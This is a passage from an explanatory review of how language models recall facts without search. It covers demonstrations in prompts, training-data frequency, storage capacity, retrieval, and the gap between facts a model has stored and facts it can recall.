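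Correct demonstrations can also lower accuracy. In *Crafting In-context Examples according to LMs' Parametric Knowledge*, Lee, Atreya and colleagues (2023) sorted demonstrations by whether the model could answer them from memory. Prompts containing only questions it could not answer made it less accurate, possibly by encouraging it to make up answers. A mixture of known and unknown questions worked best. Random selection, which Brown and colleagues used, will usually produce a mixture.

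The classification results therefore apply only partly to trivia questions. In both kinds of task, demonstrations mainly help the model use what it learned in pretraining. But a wrong answer in a trivia prompt can make the model less likely to use facts it has stored, while a classification prompt with a wrong label still shows it one of the valid labels.

### Inferring a hidden task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that a document usually keeps to one subject and style. Recognizing that a text is a short biography helps predict its next word, because biographies often give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. Xie and colleagues call such a hidden property of a document a concept. Given the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 continues "Marie Curie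 was" with "Polish", because both examples fit a concept that links names to nationalities.

If c stands for a concept, the probability of an answer is

p(answer | prompt) = Σ_c p(answer | c, prompt) × p(c | prompt),

where the sum runs over all concepts (Xie and colleagues write it as an integral). By Bayes' rule, p(c | prompt) is proportional to p(prompt | c) × p(c), so a concept gains weight if it makes the prompt likely. Suppose each demonstration is four times as likely under "nationality" as under "occupation" (an invented figure), and the two start out equally probable. After one demonstration the odds are 4 to 1, and after five they are 4⁵ to 1, or 1,024 to 1. The model then answers almost as if someone had named the task.

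Xie and colleagues proved that with enough demonstrations a perfect predictor of this kind makes the best possible predictions, provided that the right concept differs clearly enough from the others. The condition is needed because the evidence in the examples has to outweigh the unnatural transitions between them. In a real biography, "German" is seldom followed by "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial text with hidden concepts. These networks learned from demonstrations, and did better when the examples were longer or more numerous. Networks trained on text without the concepts did not have this ability.

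This account explains why random labels hurt performance so little, since the texts, the set of labels and the layout still indicate the right task. It also fits the finding that Llama 3.1 came to follow reversed labels as their number grew, because a task with reversed labels is improbable at first but each example adds evidence for it.

There is also evidence against the theory. If the order of the examples carries no information, an ideal Bayesian learner should not change its predictions, on average, after adding examples it generated itself. *AutoElicit* (2024) reports that researchers found language models violate this requirement, and argued that their in-context learning is therefore not Bayesian. Xie and colleagues also found that larger networks learned better from demonstrations than smaller ones that predicted the training text equally well, which the theory does not explain.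 It seems safer to treat the formula as only an approximate description of what models do.

Two papers from 2026 study how a model might get from the examples to a stored fact. In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues trained small Transformers on artificial text about 256 subjects, with eight kinds of facts each. The networks learned the facts but scored almost zero when the prompt was a bare list of pairs, like "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," with "Greece" as the answer. After fine-tuning on such lists for half of the subjects, they could also answer for the other half. The fine-tuning had given them a new way to reach facts they had already stored. GPT-3 could answer from such lists without fine-tuning, perhaps because web text contains many lists and tables.

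Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, built a one-layer Transformer with the facts already in its memory and trained it to output the relation and then the answer. Eight training sequences were often enough for high accuracy. In both papers, the examples identify the relation and the fact comes from the parameters. A trivia question normally states the relation, as in "Where in England was Dame Judi Dench born?", so the model has less need of examples to identify it.

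### Copying earlier patterns

Olsson and colleagues proposed a more mechanical explanation in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). An attention head is a part of the Transformer that brings information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. Two heads in successive layers can work together to continue a repeated pattern. The earlier head records the preceding token at each position. The later head, called an induction head, uses this record to identify the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token, and raises that token's probability. If the text contained "A B" and has now reached "A" again, the pair predicts "B".

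Induction heads could explain how a model keeps to the form of a trivia prompt, with a short answer after "A:", then a line break and another "Q:". Olsson and colleagues argue that these heads are also a major contributor to in-context learning in general, including in large models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a direct test on artificial token sequences. When the induction heads were switched off, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than guessing, and a 3-billion-parameter model got much worse. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) worked out how such heads form during the training of a simplified two-layer network. The time this takes grows with the square of the prompt's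 length.

However, copying cannot produce "Vitamin K" from a prompt that does not contain it. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) points out that the induction-head account covers only attention heads and leaves out the MLP layers between them, where several studies have located stored facts. In Huang and colleagues' model, attention also settled into a different pattern from an induction head's. Induction heads are the best-supported explanation for repeated patterns and layout, but they can only partly explain factual answers.

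### Learning inside the network

A further possibility is that the network carries out something like a short training run while it reads the prompt, without changing its stored parameters. The clearest case is a linear rule that predicts a number y from a list of numbers x as w · x, where w is a list of weights. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes w step by step to reduce the error. Starting from w = 0, one step on the squared errors of the examples (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ) gives w = η Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, where η is the size of the step. The prediction for a new input x is then

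η Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x).

Each earlier answer yᵢ is weighted in proportion to the similarity between its input and the new input. A simple attention layer can compute this weighted sum, since it also combines earlier items according to how well they match the current one. Huang and colleagues cite work by von Oswald and colleagues showing that Transformers can learn linear functions from a prompt in this way. *AutoElicit* mentions a 2022 study in which the predictions of trained networks closely matched those of gradient descent.

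Most of the evidence for implicit gradient descent comes from small networks trained on number problems, which are very different from a language model answering trivia. It also may not matter much for stored facts, because the formula blends the answers in the prompt, and no blend of "Chicago", "Golding" and "York" gives the name of a vitamin. Implicit gradient descent is a more plausible explanation for the "foo" and "bar" tests, where a model has to work out a new rule from the examples.

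### Order, choice and wording

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao et al., 2021) showed that GPT-3's accuracy depended heavily on which demonstrations were in the prompt. This suggests that demonstrations do more than identify the task, since otherwise any reasonable set should work about equally well. With four demonstrations, GPT-3 sorted news articles by topic with an average accuracy of 61.0%, but the standard deviation between different sets of demonstrations was 10.9 points. On a small test of whether one statement follows from another, the standard deviation was 19.4 points. More demonstrations did not always help. In sorting questions by type, GPT-3 scored 60.2% with four demonstrations and 45.6% with eight.

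Much of this came from biases toward particular labels. GPT-3 was more likely to choose labels that appeared often or near the end of the prompt, and words that are common in general, so reordering the demonstrations could change its answer. Zhao and colleagues measured the bias by giving the model an empty input such as "N/A", then divided each label's probability by its probability for the empty input. In an invented example, "positive" gets 0.7 for the empty input and 0.6 for a real review, and "negative" gets the rest. Dividing gives about 0.86 for "positive" (0.6/0.7) and 1.33 for "negative" (0.4/0.3), so the answer changes to "negative". With this correction, GPT-3's accuracy on news topics with four demonstrations rose from 61.0% to 85.9%, and the standard deviation fell to 1.3 points.

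Wording can matter as much. Krishna Kumar cites earlier work in which replacing the label "positive" with "great" changed accuracy by tens of points. But Min and colleagues found that templates written specially for a task did not consistently beat minimal ones.

The choice of demonstrations also affects scores on factual questions. When Gao and colleagues replaced random demonstrations with those most similar to the test question, Llama 2's score rose from 14.5% to 20.3% on Natural Questions and from 20.4% to 30.2% on WebQuestions. *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025) cites other work that ranks this choice as the most important factor in how well in-context learning works. A similar question shows the expected form of the answer more precisely, but it may also have the same answer as the test question. If it does, the prompt supplies the fact, and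 the score no longer measures memory alone.

Despite this sensitivity, PaLM's overall scores are more stable than the figures for GPT-3 might suggest. According to Lu and colleagues, researchers usually chose a new set of examples for each test question, including in the original tests of PaLM. The effects of better and worse sets then largely cancel out over thousands of questions. A single answer is less certain, because the model might have answered differently after another set of examples.

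### Demonstrations and current models

Most models in use today have had instruction tuning, so an instruction such as "answer with a name only" can largely replace the demonstrations used with GPT-3 and PaLM. Recent tests mostly show small gains from demonstrations, and sometimes losses. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) reports that three demonstrations helped 12 of 20 models give answers in an acceptable form. Model size did not predict which models improved, since the Qwen models with 3 and 72 billion parameters did and those with 7 and 14 billion did not. *FewMMBench* (2026), a test of models that process images and text, found that demonstrations made little difference to instruction-tuned models, while some models without that training gained more than ten points.

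Worked examples can even make models that write out their reasoning less accurate. In *From Harm to Help* (2025), examples with long reasoning lowered the accuracy of five such models on difficult mathematics and science questions, and adding more examples lowered it further. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that strong models usually did as well or better without examples, and that the examples mainly aligned the output's format.

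Demonstrations still help when the model has to learn the task from the prompt. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) placed the names of fruits on a hidden grid and gave models a list of the fruits along a random walk across it. The model then had to name the fruit two steps to the right of a given one. Solved examples from other grids, with the fruits in different places, improved the results of nine models from seven families.

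Matsutani and colleagues also examined the internal activity of three Qwen models. The researchers could read the grid's layout from this activity equally well with and without solved examples, so the models had formed a map of it either way. With examples, the information moved to a different part of the internal representation and erasing it did more damage to the answers, so the examples had made the models better at using the map they already had.

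None of these recent tests requires recalling facts from memory, so they provide only indirect evidence about closed-book questions. Still, an instruction-tuned model can learn the expected answer format from one sentence, and a trivia question already makes the task clear. It is therefore probably fairer to compare such a model's zero-shot score with PaLM's few-shot score than with PaLM's zero-shot score, as long as the instruction describes the kind of answer the test accepts.

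## How often a fact must appear in training

Demonstrations mostly help a model use facts it already has, so a closed-book score depends first on which facts the model stored in pretraining. Whether it stored a fact depends heavily on how many documents mention that fact. Outsiders cannot check this for PaLM because Google did not release its training text, but some developers have published both a model and the text it was trained on.

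### Counting documents

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) studied how well language models learn long-tail facts, which appear in few documents. For each test question, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer. A plain text search would miss some of these documents and include wrong ones, for example by confusing Florence the city with a person named Florence. They therefore used an entity linker, a program that finds names in a text and matches each one to an entry in a database. Running it over 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

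One of the paper's examples is "In what city was the poet Dante born?", with "Florence", "City of Florence" and "Italy" as accepted answers. The entity linker finds Dante Alighieri in the question. The method keeps the most common entity among the accepted answers, which is Florence. Suppose Dante appears in documents 12, 40, 77 and 305, and Florence in 12, 77 and 410 (these numbers are invented). Documents 12 and 77 mention both, so the question gets a count of 2. If a question names several entities, the method uses the one that appears most often alongside the answer.

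A document can mention both the subject of a question and its answer without stating the fact that connects them. One document might say that Dante was born in Florence, while another describes only his exile from the city. Kandpal and colleagues read one of the documents they had counted for each of 300 TriviaQA questions. A third of these documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. If the count for a question is ten, perhaps three of those documents give the answer.

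They then tested two families of open models, GPT-Neo and BLOOM, with four demonstrations in each prompt. On TriviaQA, the largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when they had around ten relevant documents and more than 55% when they had around 10,000. Accuracy rose similarly on Natural Questions. Counting documents that mention only the subject, or only the answer, also predicted accuracy over the whole test, but not on questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents. Frequent mentions of a subject are apparently not enough if few texts connect it to the answer.

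### Testing whether frequency is the cause

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare facts are just harder. The people who annotated Natural Questions, with the relevant Wikipedia page in front of them, agreed with one another most on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, so those questions were not unusually confusing.

Kandpal and colleagues ran a stronger test by changing the training text. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large web collection. They then picked 100 TriviaQA questions from each frequency band, deleted every document relevant to those questions, and trained a second model on what was left. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. On questions with few, the two models differed little, because the first could hardly answer them either. The deletions removed about 30% of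 the collection and shortened the second model's training by the same proportion. This made the second model slightly worse in general, but is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

Gu, Jedidi and Lin repeated the frequency analysis with a stricter count in *NanoKnow* (2026). They studied nanochat, a family of small models trained on a public collection of 97 million educational web pages. For each question, a program retrieved up to 100 pages and kept those containing the answer. A language model then checked whether the surrounding text answered the question. About 66% of the Natural Questions test questions had at least one page that passed. A nanochat model with 1.9 billion parameters scored almost 20% on these questions and 0.8% on the rest.

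Among the questions that passed, the models with about 2 billion parameters were more than twice as accurate on those with more than 50 supporting documents as on those with one to five. The smallest model, with 561 million parameters, answered fewer than 1% of the questions and showed no such gain, so repetition seems to help only when a model is large enough.

### How far size can compensate

Larger models do better on rare facts, but accuracy rises slowly with size. Kandpal and colleagues plotted BLOOM's accuracy on Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents against the logarithm of model size, and the points lay close to a straight line. By extending the line, they estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters, almost two million times as many as PaLM has, to match people or a strong system with search. In the paper's introduction they instead give a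 quadrillion (10¹⁵), about 1,900 times PaLM's size. Both figures are too far beyond the largest model tested to be real forecasts, but the slope within the tested range is good evidence that improving accuracy on rare facts through size alone would require much larger models.

Collecting more web text may not help much either. Kandpal and colleagues compared five text collections and found that facts covered badly in one tended to be covered badly in the others. Rank correlations between the collections were 0.87 to 0.97, where 1 would mean that two collections ranked the facts in the same order of coverage.

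Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined size and frequency in one formula. They asked models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from subjects with millions of publications to some with fewer than 50. A program then checked the titles, authors, dates and other details against databases. If P is the number of parameters and S the number of publications on the topic, their formula for the quality of the references, from 0 to 1, is

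quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) keeps the result between 0 and 1, and α, β and γ are constants fitted to the data. Across 16 models from four families, the formula explained 60% of the variation in quality. In the Llama family, a tenfold increase in parameters raised quality by about 0.22 on average. A tenfold increase in publications raised it by about 0.08 across the families.

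Smith and colleagues suggest that a network stores more facts than its internal representation has separate directions, so the facts overlap and interfere with one another. Frequent facts leave a stronger signal, and a larger network has less interference. The data fit this explanation but do not prove it. S measures repetition only roughly, because a topic with more publications also has more separate facts to learn. The test also did not specify which references to give, so it probably favoured the best-known ones.

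### Popular subjects and neglected details

Counting documents requires access to the training text. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) instead used the monthly page views of the subject's Wikipedia article, which a system can check from the question alone. They generated the roughly 14,000 questions in their test, PopQA, from database entries. The questions cover 16 kinds of facts, and their subjects vary widely in popularity.

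A late version of GPT-3 answered 35% of PopQA correctly. On the 4,000 questions with the least popular subjects, it scored 19%, while open models with 6 and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%. Almost all the benefit of size came from popular subjects. Kandpal and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger models steadily improve on rare facts. The two tests define rarity differently, and some PopQA questions are easy to guess because, for example, a person's name often suggests a nationality. If correct guesses make up much of a 15% score, they could hide a small gain in knowledge.

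Popularity also varies between facts about the same subject. *LABEL* (2026) compares models' knowledge of the uses of drugs with their knowledge of contraindications, the conditions in which a patient should not take a drug. In a closed-book multiple-choice test, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 56.0% on uses and 25.1% on contraindications. Granite 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, scored 58.7% and 12.8%. Texts name few contraindications, so a fact that matters for a drug's safe use can be rare even when the drug is well known.

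### What an average hides

A test score depends on the mix of questions. Suppose the questions fall into frequency bands, where band b makes up a share w_b of the test and the model gets a fraction a_b of it right. The score is then

score = Σ_b w_b × a_b.

A hypothetical model correctly answers 90% of questions about common facts and 20% of questions about rare ones. On a quiz with nine common questions for every rare one, it scores 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 20 = 83%. With the proportions reversed, it scores 27%. The 83% score alone doesn't reveal that the model misses four out of five questions about rare facts.

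The standard question sets resemble the first quiz. Kandpal and colleagues found that TriviaQA often asks about facts with between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents, and Mallen and colleagues found that popular subjects dominate Natural Questions. SimpleQA, a newer set, concentrates on obscure facts. Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, list closed-book scores on all three:

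| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 64.3 | 29.0 | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek-V2, 236 billion | 80.0 | 38.6 | 10.2 |
| Llama, 405 billion | 82.7 | 41.5 | 17.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion | 82.9 | 40.0 | 24.9 |

Three of these models score within two points of PaLM's 81.4% on TriviaQA, yet their SimpleQA scores range from 10.2% to 24.9%. SimpleQA's questions were selected from those that models tended to get wrong, which lowers every score in the last column but doesn't explain why models with nearly equal TriviaQA scores differ so much on SimpleQA. PaLM's TriviaQA score is therefore a poor guide to how well it would have answered questions about obscure facts.

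### How much a parameter can hold

A model might miss rare facts because it has run out of storage capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this capacity by training models on invented biographies, whose information content can be calculated exactly. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options, so a choice among n equally likely options takes log₂ n bits. Each person has a birth date (67,200 possibilities), a birth city (200), a university (300), a field of study (100) and an employer (263), for a total of about 47 bits.

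After seeing each fact 1,000 times in varied wording, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter, or one person's details in about 23 parameters. This rate held for networks of different sizes and shapes. With 100 exposures per fact, the rate was 1 bit per parameter. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) found a rate of about 3.6 bits per parameter using random data.

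At 2 bits per parameter, PaLM could store about 1.1 trillion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 14 billion bits would be more than enough for the English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. PaLM's other training text also used some of its capacity, but limited capacity is unlikely to be the main reason for its errors on Natural Questions, whose answers come from Wikipedia.

When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, the models stored 20 times less of the useful information after 100 exposures per fact than they did without the junk. After 1,000 exposures, they stored only 1.3 times less. Putting a marker such as a website's name before the useful text cut the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, because the models learned from the marker which text was worth storing. The social media conversations in PaLM's training text may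 have crowded out rare facts in a similar way, but this is a guess.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, question whether a model's capacity grows only in proportion to its size. They trained tiny one-layer networks until each had memorized a whole set of random facts, allowing up to 40,000 exposures per fact. The network's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token) had to grow only with the logarithm of the number of facts. However, the largest set had 49,920 facts, and the headline comparison leaves out the table that stores a list of numbers for every entity, even though this table grows with the data. It is therefore too early to conclude that large models could store far more than 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

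*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) reports a close link between a model's size and its recall of real facts. The test has 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity, on subjects such as the founding years of institutions and the specialties of little-known computer scientists. Across 93 open models, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. Some of this link comes from the test's design, because Li assigned questions to levels according to which of six increasingly large models could answer them, and dropped questions that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong.

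Li also compared open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Among models of equal size, scores rose by about 0.1 points a month, too little to distinguish from zero. They would have risen by about 1.3 points a month if factual recall had improved as fast as reasoning. Among models of undisclosed size, GPT-5.5 answered 82.6% of the questions correctly and Claude Fable 5 answered 80.5%. Even the strongest models got only about 22% to 28% on the most obscure level, partly by guessing. Some models also scored lower because they declined more questions.

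### Studying instead of reading once

The flat trend over time reflects how companies have trained their models, and other methods can do better. Lin and colleagues developed Active Reading, a method in which a model writes its own material for further training. Given a document, the model first proposes ways to learn the contents, such as rephrasing them, putting events on a timeline or linking a fact to related ones. It then writes a new text using each strategy.

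Lin and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, using SimpleQA questions that Wikipedia can answer. They trained it on the Wikipedia articles that contain the answers:

| Training on the articles | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 7.4 |
| Original text, repeated | 15.9 |
| Paraphrases | 25.7 |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9 |
| Active Reading | 66.3 |

Every method after the second had about 4 billion words of generated text, so the amount of text doesn't explain the differences between them. Active Reading produced the most varied text, and Lin and colleagues think this is why it worked best.

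The 66.3% score came from training aimed at one particular test. The articles, about 0.1% of Wikipedia, were chosen because they contained the answers, and the instructions described the kind of test to come. When Lin and colleagues applied the method to all 6 million articles, their 8-billion-parameter model scored 23.5% on SimpleQA, up from 7.3%. That is almost level with DeepSeek-V3, which has more than 80 times as many parameters. Scores on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which cover more popular facts, rose by only about 4 and 2 points. A model that scores low on rare facts is therefore not necessarily too small to store them, and it may already store some that it has trouble recalling.

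### Looking the answer up

The usual remedy for rare facts is to let the model search. Kandpal and colleagues first gave GPT-Neo models the Wikipedia passage containing the answer, which greatly raised accuracy, most of all on rare facts. When an ordinary search program supplied three paragraphs instead, the models did better than from memory however often the fact appeared in training, though the program was slightly worse at finding rare facts. Gu and colleagues report that supplying a passage roughly doubled the accuracy of their larger nanochat models on Natural Questions, from 25% to 50% in one case. Even with the passage, the models did better on facts they had seen more often.

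Search can also make a model's answers worse. When Mallen and colleagues added one retrieved paragraph to each PopQA question, GPT-3 went from wrong to right on 17% of the questions and from right to wrong on 10%. The paragraph contained the right answer in only 14% of the cases where GPT-3 became wrong. They therefore had the system search only when the subject's popularity fell below a threshold, which they set separately for each kind of fact. The best version reached 46.5% accuracy, about 5 points more than any system that always or never searched. The smaller models had to search for almost every question, because their memory was seldom more reliable than the retrieved text.

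Google published a larger comparison in December 2025. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, tested 15 models on one set of questions from memory and another with a search tool. Some of the results, in percent correct, were:

| Model | From memory | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| Grok 4 | 58.6 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
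| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 67.9 |

The columns are based on different questions, so the difference between them does not measure the benefit of search. The memory set has 2,104 questions about less common topics that many users had asked about. All the answers are in Wikipedia, and five open models had failed on every question. One question is who played harmonica on the theme song of the television series *The Rockford Files* (Tommy Morgan).

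The 1,884 search questions often require several facts. One asks for the sum of the birth years of three Olympic boxers, identified only by their opponents, nationalities and competitions. Cheng and colleagues discarded some candidate questions because Gemini could already answer them with search. On one group of two-step questions, earlier Gemini models scored 30% without search and 38% with it, a much smaller gain than in most rows of the table.

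The table shows that scores across all 15 models varied far more from memory (15.8% to 76.4%) than with search (60.0% to 83.8%). GPT-5 mini scored low from memory partly because it often declined to answer, but with search it beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose score from memory was about four times as high.

Models have also become better at recalling facts. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) reports that accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, another test of short answers from memory, rose from 54.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% with Gemini 3 Pro. Developers now often plan for models to use both memory and search. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a test in which a smaller model with search clearly beat a larger one without it on short factual questions. AliceAI's developers still added more factual web pages to the training text, so that the model would recall common facts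 and search for rare or recent ones.

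## Getting a stored fact out

PaLM's gains from demonstrations suggested that a language model can store a fact and still answer a closed-book question about it wrongly. Other researchers have since gotten many more correct answers from a model without changing its parameters, either by changing the form of the question or by letting the model write something before it answers.

### Reciting a passage first

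An early method of this kind used the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. *Recitation-Augmented Language Models* explains the idea with an exam question about the tenth decimal of π. A student has probably never read a sentence stating this digit, but may remember 3.1415926535 and count to the tenth decimal place. Similarly, a model has seen most facts in running text, so writing out some of that text may help it recall the one it needs.

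In this method, called recite-and-answer, each demonstration pairs a question with a passage. The model writes a passage for the test question from memory, then answers with that passage in its prompt. The program repeats this 20 times, choosing tokens partly at random so that the passages differ, and takes the most common answer. The paper also tested chain-of-thought prompting, in which the demonstrations contain written reasoning and the model writes its own before answering. The table gives exact-match scores for PaLM 62B. Each HotpotQA question requires facts from more than one article.

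| Question set | Demonstrations | Direct answer | Chain-of-thought, 20 samples | Recite-and-answer, 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 5 | 25.76 | not given | 28.70 |
| Natural Questions | 64 | 28.98 | not given | 31.34 |
| HotpotQA | 4 | 20.51 | 23.73 | 26.46 |

Direct answering used no voting, so these gains combine the effects of reciting and voting. On HotpotQA, chain-of-thought also used voting and still scored 2.7 points lower than reciting, a difference of about 28 of 1,024 questions. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that voting over 32 direct answers only marginally helped three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Voting alone therefore probably doesn't explain PaLM's gains.

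An analysis of errors on TriviaQA shows that a model can often produce the correct answer to a question it gets wrong. UL2, an open model with 20 billion parameters, answered 53% of the questions correctly by majority vote over 20 attempts. On another 20%, at least one attempt gave the correct answer, but a wrong answer got more votes. On 6%, the correct answer was in a passage the model recited, but the model never gave it as its answer. On the remaining 21%, the correct answer appeared in none of the passages or answers. Some of the outvoted answers may have been lucky guesses, but they account for more than 40% of UL2's errors, so luck probably doesn't explain them all.

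### Encoded facts and known facts

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to measure separately whether a model has stored a fact and whether it can recall that fact. Their test, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, with ten questions about each. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again.

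| Tasks | What the model receives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completion (1) | The source text up to the answer | Text about the band, ending just before Paterson's name |
| Contextual question (1) | The source text and a question | The same text, then a question asking for the bassist's name |
| Direct questions (2) | A question in two wordings | Which bassist helped to form Love and Money? |
| Reverse questions (2) | The opposite question in two wordings | Which band did Paterson form with the three musicians? |
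| Multiple choice (4) | The four questions above, each with four options | Paterson's name and three others |

Each of 13 models answered every question eight times, both with and without thinking (text that a model generates before its final answer). Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded the answers. A question's grade g is the share of correct answers among those that were clearly right or wrong:

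g = correct / (correct + incorrect).

Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded if g is above 0.5 on at least one of the two tasks with the source text, without thinking. They count it as known only if g is above 0.5 on all four direct and reverse questions. The source text resembles what the model saw in pretraining, so they treat success in either task as enough evidence of storage. Knowledge, in their view, should survive a change of wording or direction. Combining the two measures gives five profiles, shown here as percentages of facts:

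| Profile | Encoded | Known | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | yes | without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | yes | only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Recall failure | yes | no | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Inference without encoding | no | only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
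| Encoding failure | no | no | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 had encoded 95%. With thinking switched off, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34% (the paper's introduction gives 25–33%). With thinking switched on, models trained to use it recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall without it.

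The size of this gap depends partly on the definitions, because one success out of two is much easier than four out of four. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each of the six questions independently. It would pass at least one source-text task 99% of the time but all four knowledge questions only 66% of the time, even though all six are equally hard. Real successes are not independent, so the actual effect is smaller. Still, GPT-5 correctly answered direct questions about 82.9% of the facts it had encoded. Since an ordinary closed-book test has one question per fact, 17% is a better guide than a third to how often GPT-5 would miss a stored fact on one.

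In Calderon and colleagues' tests of Gemma 3, the model with 1 billion parameters directly recalled about 6% of the facts it had encoded, and the one with 27 billion recalled 47%. These figures suggest that recall improves with size, although Calderon and colleagues conclude that larger models store more facts without necessarily recalling them better. Recall failures became more common in the larger model because it had many more stored facts that it could fail to recall.

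Models are less accurate on facts that few training documents mention. The results suggest that this comes more from failed recall than from missing storage. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% from the most-visited fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% from the least-visited pages and 84.6% from the most-visited. Thinking helped more with the rarely visited pages and narrowed this difference from about 21 points to 12.5. All these facts came from the openings of encyclopedia articles, and the parameters may hold much less of what appears only in obscure documents.

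The wording of the questions made surprisingly little difference to the overall success rate. Calderon and colleagues compared questions that kept the source's wording with more conversational versions in 104 statistical tests, and found no significant effect after correcting for the number of tests. The tests covered only two clear wordings of each question. A reworded question set should therefore get a similar score, but the answer to a single question could still change, as it did in cases like *War Horse*. The overall rate stays the same if as many facts become harder with the new wording as become easier.

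### Could the models be guessing?

Completing a source passage does not strictly prove that a model has stored the fact. The passages are typically about 100 words long, and a model might infer the answer by combining clues in the passage with other things it has learned. For example, it could name Bobby Paterson because it associates him with bass guitar and the Glasgow music scene, without having stored who founded Love and Money.

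Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by filtering out answers that the text made easy to guess. The smallest Gemma 3 model received the same passages and succeeded on only 14% of the facts, so the passages do not make the answers obvious. But a larger model is better at guessing. Thinking turned at most about 20% of unencoded facts into known ones, which suggests that most were hard to work out. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because in that test the models had no source text and had to answer all four questions.

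Guessing may inflate the encoding figures somewhat, particularly for weaker models with more facts missing, but it can't account for most of the gap in GPT-5. If GPT-5 had stored only the 62% of facts that it knew without thinking, it would have had to guess about 88% of the rest correctly to appear to have encoded as many as it did. That is hard to believe for facts such as the names of bassists. Even if it could guess half of the facts it had not stored, it would have stored about 91% of all the facts. A stronger check would use passages about events after a model's training ended, because the model could complete those correctly only by guessing or inference.

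Multiple-choice tests are easier to pass by inference. *Knowing Without Naming* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave six open models definitions and asked for the word. When the researchers replaced the right option with a wrong word that partly fitted the definition, the models chose that word in 28–41% of cases. With the right word back among the options, the models chose it 48 to 61 percentage points more often than they had chosen the decoy. So the models were using some information about the word itself, but a good part of the multiple-choice score could come from matching options to the definition.

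Xia and colleagues also devised a test without options. They took words that a model had failed to produce in 21 attempts and supplied the first letter. Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters, for example, kept answering "isolationism" when the word was "unilateralism". Given the first letter, "u", it produced the right word in all 20 new attempts. Twenty further attempts without a hint recovered 11.2% of the English words, while 20 with the correct first letter recovered 61.6%. When the words were invented, models given the first letter never produced them in 1,600 cases.

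Even this does not fully separate recall from searching through known words for one that fits both the letter and the definition. The effect also did not carry over to other kinds of facts, including arithmetic, where the same kind of hint recovered only 2.0% of 300 items. The experiment is good evidence that models have words they fail to produce, but it offers little direct support for the same claim about founders and birth dates.

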